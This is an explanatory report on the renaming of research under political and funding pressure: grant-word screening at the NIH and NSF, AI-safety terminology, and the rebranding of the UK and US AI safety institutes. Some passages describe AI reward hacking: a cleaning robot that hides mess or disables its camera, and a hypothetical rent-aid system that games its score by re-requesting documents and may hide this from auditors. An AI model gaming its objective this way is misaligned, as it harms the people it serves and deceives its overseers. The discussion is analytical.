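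Some lists covered work that few people would consider political. In March 2025 managers at the Agriculture Department's research service told staff to avoid more than 100 words and phrases in agreements and contracts. The environmental news outlet Grist (2026) published part of the leaked memo, which lists "diesel", "safe drinking water" and "tile drainage" as well as "climate change" and "global warming".

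The NIH's guidance of 4 March 2025 came close to ordering relabelling. According to *Still funded, no longer counted* (2026), it sorted awards by how large a part DEI played in them. It required the removal of "DEI language" from awards that did not support DEI activities, so the agency objected to the wording of projects whose content it accepted. A federal judge struck down the directives in June, but in December the NIH introduced software to screen applications for flagged terms. *Nature* published 235 of these terms in June 2026. If an application contains a flagged term, the programme officer has to renegotiate its language or scope with the applicant, or scrap it.

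NIH leaders have denied that any words are banned. According to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Characterizing Coerced Word Removal from NIH Grants in Fiscal Year 2026*, a programme officer asked the director, Jay Bhattacharya, whether he knew that staff were being told to have words removed. He replied that this was against his orders and that "there is no banned word list". Government Executive (2026) reports that the agency had not given employees the list of words its software flagged, so some pooled the terms that had caused trouble before. 27unihted (2026), in *Fact Check, Part 3*, an account by critics of the screening, says the NIH had removed many names of racial and ethnic groups from the list by mid-April 2026 but was still flagging "Latinx".

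This uncertainty probably leads people to remove more words than the agency wants. One NIH programme officer told the health news site STAT, "There is no ground truth," and did not know whether it had been necessary to censor a particular scientist's work.

Officials can also find unwelcome research without keyword lists. *US keywords* describes how staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team associated with Elon Musk, reviewed National Endowment for the Humanities grants. They used keywords, but they also gave grant descriptions to ChatGPT and asked whether each one related "at all to DEI". A synonym can get a proposal past a keyword search, but it is less likely to get it past a language model asked about the subject of the research. A court later declared the mass cancellation of those grants unlawful.

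### Abstracts and titles at the NIH

In December 2025 *The BMJ*, a medical journal, published a study in which Harvard Medical School researchers analysed the abstracts of 17,701 new NIH grants from 2024 and 2025. They counted words from a list based on reports by the New York Times and the writers' organisation PEN America. According to BMJ Group, the journal's publisher, the listed words became 25% less frequent between January 2024 and June 2025.

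The list had about 240 terms. Campus Reform's *Study shows steep decline in ‘diversity’ wording in NIH grants* (2025), an article in a conservative outlet, names some of them, including "transgender", "implicit bias", "race" and "identity". Some of these words also have nonpolitical uses in medicine and biology, such as the "identity" of a cell. These uses add noise to the count, although there is no obvious reason for them to have declined in 2025.

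The researchers also compared the 2024 and 2025 abstracts of 1,967 grants. Listed words disappeared at ten times the rate of other words. This is the strongest evidence in the study, because both abstracts in each pair describe the same grant, so a change in the kinds of projects the NIH was funding can't explain the difference. But the comparison leaves out the scientists who fared worst, because cancelled grants have no 2025 abstract.

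The sharpest fall came between October and November 2024, from 11.11 listed words per thousand to 5.42, a drop of 51%. This timing is odd because the researchers thought the likely cause of the overall fall was Trump's executive orders (Medthority, 2025), which he signed after taking office two months later.

Applicants may have begun to censor themselves as soon as Trump won the election on 5 November. This could explain some of the fall, since they can revise an abstract shortly before an award. But they usually write their proposals many months before the NIH makes a decision, so they must have written most of the abstracts published in November before the election. Self-censorship could have halved the rate within weeks only if a large share of applicants had edited their abstracts after the election, before any official asked them to.

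The NIH's own staff may also have acted early. *More advance compliance with anti diversity forces from the NIH* (DrugMonkey, 2025), a blog post, describes two calls for applications meant to make the research workforce more diverse. The NIH reissued one on 8 November 2024 with a new statement that it "may not use race, ethnicity or sex" to choose winners. It then reissued the other without the phrase "to Promote Workforce Diversity" in its title. The changes are good evidence that some officials were backing away from diversity efforts before anyone ordered them to. But they can't have caused the November fall, because they applied to people who had not yet submitted their proposals.

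The Senate report of 9 October came out at about the right time, but it concerned a different agency and nobody was enforcing it.

The most likely explanation is that the mix of grants changes from month to month. *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026), a report by the Association of American Medical Colleges, notes that awards usually speed up towards the end of the federal financial year. The year begins on 1 October, so October and November are probably quiet months, when a batch of grants from one programme on, say, health disparities could push up the average.

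The study's figures also suggest that October was unusual. If the rate stayed at 5.42 until June 2025, and this was 25% below the January 2024 rate, then the January rate was about 7.2, well below October's 11.11. If January's rate was instead as high as October's, the rate must have recovered to about 8.3 by June. Either way, the 51% figure exaggerates the lasting change. Comparing October and November in earlier years would be a good test of this.

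Jeremy Berg, a former NIH leader who now advises the campaign group Stand Up for Science, used a simpler method to study titles. In August 2025 a colleague said the NIH had renewed his grant only after he and his co-workers changed its title and abstract. Most NIH grants last several years, and researchers must submit a progress report before they receive each year's money. The NIH normally approves 98% or 99% of these renewals, and the titles usually stay the same. Berg compared the 2024 and 2025 titles of renewed grants in the agency's public database and found 777 that differed.

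Some of these edits corrected typing errors. But the vast majority removed words like "equity" and "disparities", according to STAT's *Banned words, genericized brands, and organ donation opt-out policies* (2025), which summarises a longer article by its reporter Anil Oza. Oza contacted 150 outside researchers to find five who would talk to him. Berg's count used a list of words fixed in advance, while the *BMJ* study looked at which words had gone. Both found that scientists removed words the administration disliked from the descriptions of grants the NIH had already approved.

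### "Climate change" at the National Science Foundation

Grist found that 889 NSF grants mentioned "climate change" in their titles or abstracts in 2023, and 148 did in 2025. It reported this as a 77% fall, but the two counts imply 83%. The 77% may be measured from 2021, as in Grist's chart of climate terms, which would put the 2021 count at about 640. It could also be the fall in the share of grants that mention the phrase, if the NSF made about 28% fewer grants in 2025 than in 2023.

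Over the same period, "extreme weather" became more common in NSF grants. Grist infers that applicants were using it to replace "climate change", and the testimony it collected supports this. Trent Ford, the Illinois climatologist who now writes about "weather extremes", says it "feels dirty" to avoid the term "climate change", but he gave in because a graduate student's pay could depend on a grant. But the NSF may also have favoured proposals that were about storms in the first place. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to check whether the people who now write "extreme weather" used to write "climate change".

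Some of the words that disappeared had never described the research very well. Late in the Biden administration, Ford's team applied for an NSF grant to study how climate affects Midwestern farming, and the proposal included a line about talking to a diverse group of farmers. Ford says that by the time the NSF reviewed it, language required four months earlier was "a death sentence". The agency asked the team to promise to consult "all American farmers" instead, and approved the grant in April 2025. A researcher told NPR's Noguchi (2025) that the NIH had also once required applicants to write about equity and disparities in every grant.

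These requirements mean that the counts for 2023 and 2024 were probably inflated. Scientists had added words to please one administration and then removed them to please the next, so part of the fall is a return to normal. The earlier wording later harmed some scientists' work. An Agriculture Department scientist told Grist about a project to grow plants without soil, which officials had labelled as climate research to satisfy the Biden administration. DOGE cancelled it along with everything else marked "CC", for climate change. As with cybernetics in the Soviet Union, whether a name protected or endangered research depended on the government in power, but in this case the name did not fit the research.

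New wording can also outlast the pressure that produced it. Austin Becker, who studies ports and storms at the University of Rhode Island, began writing "coastal resilience" instead of "climate" during Trump's first term. He told Grist that he and his colleagues have "kind of just stuck with that ever since", even through four years of an administration that welcomed the word "climate".

### Rewording, giving up and refusal

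If an agency funds 100 grants that mention "health equity" in one year and 40 the next, the fall of 60 could have different causes. Perhaps 50 applicants changed the phrase but continued the research, and the agency refused 10 others. Or perhaps 10 changed the phrase, 20 gave up the topic, and the agency refused 30. Much more research on health equity survives in the first case.

Refusals are the easiest to overlook because public grant databases list only funded projects. AAMC reports that the NIH made significantly fewer awards in 2025 than in 2024, and fewer still in 2026, although it spent its whole budget in both years. Fewer grants would make almost any phrase turn up less often, which affects Grist's counts if the NSF also made fewer awards. The *BMJ* researchers avoided this problem by counting words per thousand. But their method can't correct for an agency refusing proposals on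 certain topics, because the remaining abstracts will use the flagged words less often even if nobody has reworded anything.

Cancelled grants are easier to trace. In September 2026 researchers brought a class action against the NIH over its grant screening, and the ACLU's *Researchers Challenge NIH Screening of Grants for Disfavored Viewpoints* (2026) describes some of their cases. Ann Cohen of the University of Pittsburgh lost funding for a study of Alzheimer's disease in high-risk communities. She had to cancel participants' appointments, and some will not receive the results she had promised them.

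Scientists who give up a topic leave hardly any trace in grant records, so the best evidence is still what they tell researchers like Kempner. If her survey is any guide, rewording is about three times as common as dropping studies. But her respondents had kept their funding, while scientists in 2025 were watching colleagues lose theirs, so the share who give up a topic is probably higher now. CIDRAP's *NIH grant terminations had outsized effect on minority researchers, data suggest* reports that the researchers behind one survey fear the system will push out scientists who can't or won't "pivot" to new topics.

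*Science under Threat?* examines economists' working papers, which are early versions of research that the government does not directly control. It finds that the restrictions on words affected even papers that acknowledged no federal funding, and interprets this as a sign of self-censorship. American output also fell relative to British output after 2025, particularly on sensitive subjects, but the estimates are imprecise.

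Economists who don't have a federal grant may hope to get one later, which would explain why they avoid the words in papers as well as proposals. It is less clear whether they also avoided the subjects. The study's two tests meant to separate changes of wording from changes of research question both depend on the flagged words, so an economist who kept studying unequal pay but described it in new words could look the same as one who had switched to studying interest rates.

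Sometimes officials ask for changes to the research itself. R&D World's *NIH employees warn of institutionalized destruction one year after Bethesda Declaration* cites a report in *Science* that staff of the Department of Health and Human Services recommended adding genetic influences to a depression study in its fourth year. An NIH employee, Jenna Norton, said officials had sometimes asked researchers three years into a study to change the outcome it measures. A count of flagged words would miss this redirection if the researchers kept their old title.

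It can also be hard to tell whether scientists have changed their research or only its description. Ethan Roberts, a union president at an Agriculture Department laboratory in Illinois, told Grist that his colleagues studying weather and soybean diseases might now write that a disease behaves a certain way under certain conditions, rather than that the conditions cause the behavior. "It's just changing the focus," he said. The experiment might be identical, but readers will learn less about what a warmer climate would do to soybeans.

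A clinician who works with veterans told Noguchi about a more serious loss. She studies why rural veterans, especially women, see doctors less and die younger than veterans in cities. Her colleagues were passing around lists of words to avoid, which included "women" and "female". "We're actively omitting really important details," she said. Her research continued, but someone who relied on her description of it could miss its particular attention to women.

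### Looking for words that have gone

The scientists Kempner studied had removed the words she would have searched for to find out whether the NIH had cut its funding for research on sex. They removed them because they believed the Traditional Values Coalition had found their grants by searching the same public database. A fall in the number of grants mentioning "gay" or "condom" could therefore mean that the NIH was funding less of the research or that the scientists were hiding it better. Congress and the public could now see less of what the NIH was paying for, which Kempner saw as an unintended result of congressional oversight.

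The same difficulty affects the newer counts. *Share of NSF Grants With DEI Language Reaches Lowest Point Since 2001*, an article in the conservative Washington Free Beacon, describes an analysis by Leif Rasmussen. He would presumably have been glad to report that such research had declined, but he warned in the article that applicants might be changing their terms while doing the same work. He planned to follow individual scientists who used to get such grants, to see whether they were still funded and what they now wrote. This is probably the best approach anyone has suggested, because a scientist's name stays the same when the vocabulary changes, but it misses people who never got a first grant.

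The *BMJ* researchers recommend searching by meaning instead. A method called word embedding turns words or passages into lists of numbers, so that texts about similar things get similar numbers. It could place "women at risk" near older grants on sex workers even though they share no keywords. It would work less well on Roberts's soybeans, because the new wording leaves out part of the meaning. Searching grants also doesn't replace reading the papers that come out of them.

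Scientists who want to hide their work from a keyword search also have to keep finding new words. According to the class action against the NIH, the agency built its screening tool from words that had appeared often in the grants it cancelled in 2025. If the NIH keeps updating the tool in the same way, synonyms that are safe now could be flagged later. Universities have begun to automate their response as well. *GrantCheck* studies an AI tool that helps researchers bring the language of their proposals into line with the new policies. As such tools spread, proposals on quite different subjects may sound more alike.

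*Still funded, no longer counted* examines the same problem in government statistics, where the 2025 reviews changed what counts as minority health research. Its title refers to grants that kept their money but dropped out of the official total. Anyone who uses that total to judge how much the NIH spends on minority health will get a lower figure than before, even if many of the same studies are still going on.

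## Alignment, safety, ethics and trustworthiness as names for AI research, 2000 to 2024

Between 2000 and 2024, researchers who study harm from AI, along with their funders, took up the names "friendly AI", "alignment", "AI safety", "AI ethics", "responsible AI" and "trustworthy AI". Only "friendly AI" has largely dropped out of use, so the same paper can often go under several of the others. These researchers have mostly had too many names to choose from, while American scientists applying for grants in 2025 were trying to avoid words that officials disliked.

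### From the Singularity Institute to alignment

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, according to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a page on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. The "singularity" is a hypothetical point at which machines become so intelligent that nobody can predict what happens next. Yudkowsky called the goal "friendly AI", meaning a machine more intelligent than people that would still act for their good.

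The institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013. Singularity University, a separate organisation, had bought the institute's annual conference the month before, and the institute had agreed to change its name to avoid confusion between the two. MIRI (2013) explained that the new name came out of market research, in which researchers said they could feel awkward working somewhere with a name that sounded too narrow or "partisan". They also warned that the institute's work might change, so a general name would be safer.

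Although MIRI told its supporters that its mission was the same, its work had changed. It had sold the conference and handed its training in rational thinking to another organisation, and its *Welcome to Intelligence.org* (2013) describes a recent shift from "movement-building" to technical research. The institute had chosen that shift itself and then picked a name to suit it.

By July 2022 MIRI had received over $14.7 million from Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker with roots in effective altruism, and about $1.6 million from two smaller funds. Its sober name probably did little to attract this money, because these donors already took the dangers of very intelligent machines seriously and would probably have accepted the word "singularity". The name was more likely to matter to the researchers MIRI wanted to hire.

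"Alignment" became common in the mid-2010s. It is more precise than "friendly", which suggests a pleasant character, because an aligned machine is one that pursues the goals its designers or society want it to pursue. Researchers could then split the problem into outer alignment, whether the objective that designers give a system captures what they want, and inner alignment, whether the trained system pursues that objective.

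The word "alignment" has since become vaguer as more people have used it. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe alignment as a goal that safety and ethics researchers share, then list it as one technique within safety.

### Safety as the prevention of accidents

Roytburg and Miller trace AI safety to Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who worried that superintelligent machines could wipe out humanity. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, turned this worry into a research programme for ordinary computer scientists. The paper used "safety" to mean preventing accidents, in which a badly designed system does unintended harm.

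"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) uses an office-cleaning robot as its running example. The robot might knock over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room, which is a negative side effect. If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it might cover the mess up or switch off its own camera, which is reward hacking. Its owner can't check every job, so it has to learn from occasional feedback, a problem called scalable oversight. It should not experiment with putting a wet mop in an electrical socket (safe exploration). Habits it learned in an office might be dangerous on a factory floor, a problem of robustness to distributional shift.

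A researcher could work on any of these five problems without believing in superintelligence. But Roytburg and Miller link three of them to older fears: side effects to Bostrom's story of a machine that turns everything into paperclips, reward hacking to Yudkowsky's scenarios of deceptive machines, and scalable oversight to the problem of supervising something cleverer than its supervisors. The 2016 paper therefore kept some of the older questions but replaced philosophical argument with experiments on learning systems. This was more than a relabelling, although the everyday name must have helped with recruitment.

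The NSF, a general science funder, offered money later. In February 2023 it invited proposals for a programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, run with Open Philanthropy and an allied foundation, Good Ventures. The NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) set deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024. The stated reason was that AI systems were growing quickly, gaining new abilities and entering high-stakes settings, where accuracy and efficiency are not enough. The programme was worth $20 million and took a year to negotiate, according to *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, a post on the Alignment Forum. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant towards it, and the NSF later announced awards of $10.9 million.

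The call for proposals excluded projects that would make systems safer mainly by improving their ordinary performance, such as their accuracy on standard tasks. Without this rule, almost anyone in machine learning could have applied by arguing that a system that makes fewer mistakes is safer, a practice critics call "safetywashing". Funders rarely try to stop applicants from relabelling their work, and this one relied on a precise definition to do so.

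Funders and people who wanted precise terms did not always use the same words. Open Philanthropy filed its NSF grant under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence", which is neither "safety" nor "alignment". *Concrete Problems* appeared seven years before the NSF programme opened, so it could hardly have used the word "safety" to win that money. Applicants to the programme in 2023 had an obvious reason to use the word.

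### Ethics, fairness and responsibility

*Whose Safety?* (2026), by Silva and Serena Oduro, traces AI ethics to a different origin, research on systems already in use. Researchers had found that face analysis programs made more errors on some groups than on others, and that a health algorithm referred too few Black patients for extra care. They named their subject after the qualities they found missing, such as fairness, accountability and transparency.

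Two conferences on these subjects began in 2018. One used the abbreviation FAT* until 2020 and has used FAccT since 2021. The change replaced an unfortunate acronym, and the conference kept its subject and seems to have lost nothing by it.

"Responsible AI" is popular with companies and usually describes the people who build and use a system rather than the system itself. Academics also use it as an umbrella term. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) puts both safety and ethics under it.

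Companies funded some of the research on AI ethics, and some academics distrusted their motives. Times Higher Education reports that Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, told university leaders at a conference in Paris that big technology firms were funding university research on ethics to look as if they were acting, and so delay regulation. He called this "ethics washing". If he was right, the firms were paying for the name "ethics" more than for the findings, though the researchers they funded could still do honest work.

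### Trustworthy AI

Metzinger had been one of 52 members of an expert group that the European Commission appointed to write ethics guidelines for AI. The group published a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments, and presented the final version in April 2019. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) say that trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, and set out seven requirements. One is "technical robustness and safety". The others ask developers to keep people in control of the system, protect personal data, be open about how the system works, avoid unfair bias, consider the effects on society and the environment, and make someone answerable for the results.

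Safety is therefore half of one requirement out of seven. The same requirement covers security, since the explanation says that systems must be resilient and secure. Most of the concerns of AI ethics have their own requirements.

The name "trustworthy AI" came from a funder, and its purpose was partly commercial. According to *Vertrauenswürdige KI Made in Germany und Europe* ("Trustworthy AI made in Germany and Europe"), the German government and the EU hoped it would be a selling point against American and Chinese competitors. *Concrete Problems*, by contrast, had been meant to attract other researchers.

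In Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, Metzinger called the phrase "trustworthy AI" "conceptual nonsense", because only people can be trustworthy. He also called the guidelines a compromise he was not proud of and the best text in the world on the subject. His objection has some force. People who board a plane rely on the engineers and inspectors behind it, and if they came to trust the machine instead, they might pay less attention to the company that made it. But the guidelines define the phrase with a list that a developer can check, and the phrase is riskier when people use it without that list. The list would be just as useful under another title.

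He also objected to what the list left out. In AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines*, he said that he and Urs Bergmann, who develops algorithms for the retailer Zalando, were asked to define "red lines", things nobody in Europe should ever do with AI. The seven published requirements describe qualities to aim for and include no list of prohibitions. AlgorithmWatch blames industry for weakening the guidelines.

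The U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a framework for managing AI risk in January 2023. Its chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. The first is that a system is valid and reliable, meaning that it does its intended job consistently, and the other six depend on this. The system should also be safe, secure, transparent, explainable, protective of privacy, and fair.

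NIST defines each characteristic of trustworthy AI, and it treats "safe" and "secure" as separate. A safe system doesn't, under defined conditions, endanger human life, health, property or the environment. Developers can make a system safer by simulating its use, testing it in its intended setting, monitoring it and being able to shut it down. A secure system prevents unauthorised access to keep its data and workings confidential, intact and available. The main security concerns are attacks such as poisoning the training data or stealing the model. A system can be safe without being secure, or secure without being safe. NIST warns that organisations will often have to trade one characteristic off against another.

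For NIST, "trustworthy AI" includes both safety and security, but its idea of safety differs slightly from that of the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems*. A robot that hides a mess to earn its reward would count as an accident in that paper, but it endangers nobody, so NIST would be more likely to call it invalid or unreliable.

A long list is also easy to edit. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) now opens with a notice that the White House told the agency in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST can remove those references and keep the word "trustworthy" on the cover. When governments began to set up institutes for testing AI in 2023, Britain and the United States chose the shorter name "safety".

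### One failure under several names

Suppose a city uses an AI system to handle applications for help with rent, and its developers train it to close cases quickly. Under the city's rules, a case closes automatically if the applicant doesn't answer a request within ten days. The system learns to ask people for documents they have already sent. Many don't reply, so their cases close and the system's score goes up.

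An alignment researcher would note that the developers rewarded the system for closing cases, while the city wanted correct decisions. This is a failure of outer alignment, because the system did what its training encouraged. The researcher might also worry that a more capable system would do the same thing and hide it from auditors. The researcher's reading list would start with Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

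A safety researcher in the tradition of the 2016 paper would call it reward hacking, cite that paper, and look for a fix. The developers could reward the system only for decisions that a human reviewer agrees with, and have staff check a random sample to limit the cost. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classify reward hacking as a risk from "lack of control enforcement", along with sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

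Someone in AI ethics would probably start with the applicants. People who have just moved, or who don't read English well, are the least likely to answer a puzzling letter, so they would lose the most. The ethicist would then ask whether applicants can appeal, who decided that speed was what mattered, and whether the city should be using the system at all. The obvious precedent is the health algorithm that referred too few Black patients. It used the cost of patients' past care to estimate how ill they were, but less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients.

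That is also a case of developers choosing the wrong target, like the rent system. A safety researcher could learn from it but might never come across it, because most people know it as a study of racial bias. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's list of ethics risks includes "side effects of greedy agent behavior", which could have come from *Concrete Problems*.

A security specialist would have little to say, since nobody attacked the system. They would have more to say if a landlord had tampered with the system's score. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh class tampering with rewards from outside as an adversarial attack.

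An official using the NIST framework would check the system against each item on its list. The system isn't valid, because it doesn't do the job the city bought it for. It isn't fair or transparent, and it may not be safe if people lose their homes. It could still be secure. The official would notice more of the problems than any of the specialists, but would have to ask them how to fix the training or design an appeal.

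### How far apart safety and ethics are

Roytburg and Miller measured the separation between safety and ethics research by looking at who coauthors papers with whom. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025, and kept those that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords and that a language model classified as relevant. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They labeled papers with only safety keywords as pure safety, papers with only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and the remaining 9.5% as mixed. They classified authors the same way, based on their papers.

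In the study, 83.1% of co-authorships were between people in the same field, significantly more than when the field labels were assigned at random on the same network. The version published in July 2026 has the same figure.

The 83.1% figure needs some care, because 2,328 (51%) of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers were mixed. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations were with other safety researchers, and 68.2% of ethics researchers' collaborations were with other ethics researchers. These percentages imply about 277 co-authorships within safety and 214 within ethics for every 100 between the two fields, so 491 of every 591, or 83.1%, were within one field. This matches the reported figure without a separate category for mixed authors, so the calculation must have either left them out or assigned each of them to a field. If it left them out,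 the figure ignores the half of the network most likely to connect the two fields. If it assigned them to fields, many of the authors whom Roytburg and Miller describe as "exclusively focused" on one field were not.

Their claim that the connection between safety and ethics researchers is fragile is also weaker than it looks. The top 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the two groups, but the figure is still 86.4% when the labels are assigned at random. A few prolific people connect almost everyone in this network, whatever they work on. Better evidence of a gap is that only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs can reach each other through five or fewer co-authorships, compared with 21.5% under random labels, a real but modest difference.

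Roytburg and Miller note that ethics researchers who study transparency and safety researchers who study interpretability are both concerned with opaque models. If the two groups prefer different words, a keyword count will separate them even when they do similar work.

Silva instead used a language model to sort papers by their main focus, based on the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers accepted at ten conferences from 2020 to 2025. Safety papers rose from 34 (0.5%) in 2020 to 1,282 (6.4%) in 2025, when they overtook ethics papers (1,213). But the size of the field depends heavily on the definition. Silva counted work on highly capable systems, misuse and loss of control, and left out most work on making ordinary models robust and explainable. Roytburg and Miller's broader safety category includes both robustness and explainability.

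Researchers in the two fields seem to write about different things. Of the safety abstracts, 11% mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the ethics abstracts. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about controlling AI systems, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological weapons, the risks the field is best known for. This work is probably more common than the conference papers suggest, because companies and nonprofit groups publish much of it as reports and preprints, which Silva did not count.

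Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found more overlap. They compared 1,770 papers from the two ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers, most of them collected from the websites of laboratories and individual researchers. Some topics appeared almost entirely in one group, such as workplace management by algorithm in the ethics papers and self-improving systems in the safety papers. But both groups covered opaque models, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, malicious use and poor information about training data. Their abstracts also became more alike over the years, mainly because the safety papers moved closer to the ethics ones. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that AI writing tools may be making everyone's abstracts sound the same.

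### Disagreement or an effect of names

Many people in AI safety and AI ethics would say the two fields are separate because they disagree. Critics of AI safety argue that worrying about unlikely catastrophes takes money, talent and attention away from people AI is already harming. Critics of AI ethics reply that demands for justice are often too vague for an engineer to act on. Silva quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who called the prospect of machines replacing us "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". Silva argues that what counts as a safety issue depends on who is harmed, and that harm to Black people is excluded because of the AI safety movement's intellectual roots in eugenics.

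The argument that the names are to blame for the divide between AI safety and AI ethics rests on work that could belong to both fields. Silva found several papers showing that filters for toxic language, and in one case alignment training, harm racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. The filters and alignment training are safety methods, but the papers describe their faults in the vocabulary of ethics. Of 254 papers that focus on race, only three describe the harm as a safety problem. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that when two communities share venues but avoid each other's questions, one can end up "rediscovering" the other's ideas without citing them.

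Philosophical disagreement and separate names, conferences and funders probably each explain part of the divide between AI safety and AI ethics. If everyone adopted a single name, they would still argue about whether to spend money on preventing extinction or discrimination. But both sides agree that a system that cheats applicants out of help with their rent is bad. If they read different papers about such a system, names, conferences and funders explain that better than philosophy does.

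The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI was founded to bring AI safety and AI ethics together. Roytburg and Miller, who published their paper at its conference, point out that the association's calls for papers still tend to put the two fields in separate tracks.

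## Official renamings from AI safety to security, standards and super intelligence, 2023 to 2026

In November 2023 Britain and the United States each announced a government body called the AI Safety Institute to test the most capable AI models. In February 2025 the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and in June the Trump administration turned the American one into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

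In most of the earlier cases, researchers chose a new name to get money, distance themselves from a rival or get a fairer hearing from reviewers, but here the government funding the institute chose it. A government already knows what its own institute does, so the new name must be meant for others, such as voters, companies or allies. The government also publishes the institute's remit, which makes it easier than usual to check whether the work changed with the name.

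### Britain's fourth name

The British government created the Foundation Model Taskforce in 2023. It became the Frontier AI Taskforce that September and the AI Safety Institute in November, when Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025 at the Munich Security Conference. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had chaired it since it was a taskforce, stayed on as chair.

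In *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025), the UK government's press release on the renaming, Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change". The press release also introduced a new criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office on subjects such as the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. It stated that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

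Ten days later, in *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) addressed the apparent contradiction by describing the new name as a better fit for "the priorities they have always focussed on". Hogarth had made the same point in the press release. If they were right, the old name had been misleading and the government was only correcting it.

They were mostly right, since bias was a small part of the institute's work. But when the government set up the institute in November 2023, it planned to test models for their effects on society as well as for dangerous capabilities, weak safeguards and loss of control. The institute's early findings, published in February 2024, included tests for bias in language and image models.

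The department did not simply move that work to another office. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that his department was addressing bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance (ways of checking that AI systems are fit to use). The challenge was a competition the government launched in 2023, with up to £400,000 for projects on bias in particular uses, such as healthcare. It was useful, but it already existed and did not involve testing the largest models before their release.

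The institute had never made freedom of speech one of its subjects, so it is harder to say what it gave up by not focusing on it. The phrase makes more sense as a message to Washington. Three days before Kyle's announcement, Vice President JD Vance had told the AI summit in Paris, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety". On the day of the announcement, he accused European governments, including Britain's, of suppressing speech in an address in Munich. Kyle's own explanation, in his letter, was that the change matched what the public expected of such an institute. He may have believed that, but public expectations don't explain the timing.

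### What the British institute did next

The AI Security Institute published a research agenda in May 2025. Much of it fits the new name, including work on cyber-attacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crime. But it also covers AI systems that act on their own, AI's influence on people's beliefs and emotions, and methods for keeping control of models that may not share their developers' goals. Researchers had been calling those subjects "safety" or "alignment" for years. The institute also used the older term for its most conspicuous new programme, the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million that it launched that July and raised with the Canadian government, companies and foundations.

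Kyle had allowed for this. He told Onwurah that harm might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them, and cited the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the evidence led by Yoshua Bengio. He also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed. In his statement to Parliament, he praised American companies for taking security seriously and said Britain needed to scrutinise every model regardless of its origin, which was probably a diplomatic reference to Chinese models.

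The institute also kept its staff, tools and abbreviation, AISI. It had more than 30 technical staff in May 2024 and over 100 about a year later. Before the change, it had released Inspect, free software for testing models, and had tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI jointly with its American counterpart. It continued to develop Inspect and test models afterwards. In December 2025 it published a *Frontier AI Trends Report* on how quickly models were improving at tasks such as hacking and laboratory biology.

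These changes look like relabelling, except that testers no longer seem to have a brief to study effects on society. In 2023, a tester with that brief might have looked at the city rent system described earlier, which learns to close cases by asking applicants for documents they have already sent. By 2025, this would have been outside the tester's job, because nobody attacks that system or uses it to commit a crime.

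Heidy Khlaaf is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. Khlaaf (2025) welcomed the prospect that the AI Security Institute might investigate military uses of AI, because commercial models have security holes and can leak their training data. But she feared that officials would use the word "security" to justify superficial checks and clear these systems too early. She also wanted the testers insulated from partnerships with industry. The government had announced an agreement with Anthropic the same day to explore using AI in public services. A different unit of Kyle's department had negotiated it, but the AI Security Institute tests Anthropic's models, so her concern was reasonable.

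### Standards and innovation in the United States

The American institute was part of NIST, the federal standards agency. NIST also formed a consortium of companies, universities and other organisations, which had about 200 industry partners when it launched in 2024. The institute and the consortium both grew out of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office. The institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, left a few weeks later.

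The work began to change before the names did. In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had sent consortium members a revised research agreement. NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members and asked them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". It had also dropped the earlier agreement's requests to find and fix models that discriminated by race, gender, age or wealth, and to develop tools for tracing where online content came from.

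NIST changed what consortium members were supposed to do when it deleted the request to fix discriminatory models. Deleting "AI fairness" from a list of skills might have been only a change of wording, like the synonyms that scientists put into their grant titles. The consortium kept "Safety" in its name for another fourteen months, so the date of its renaming does not show when its members' task changed.

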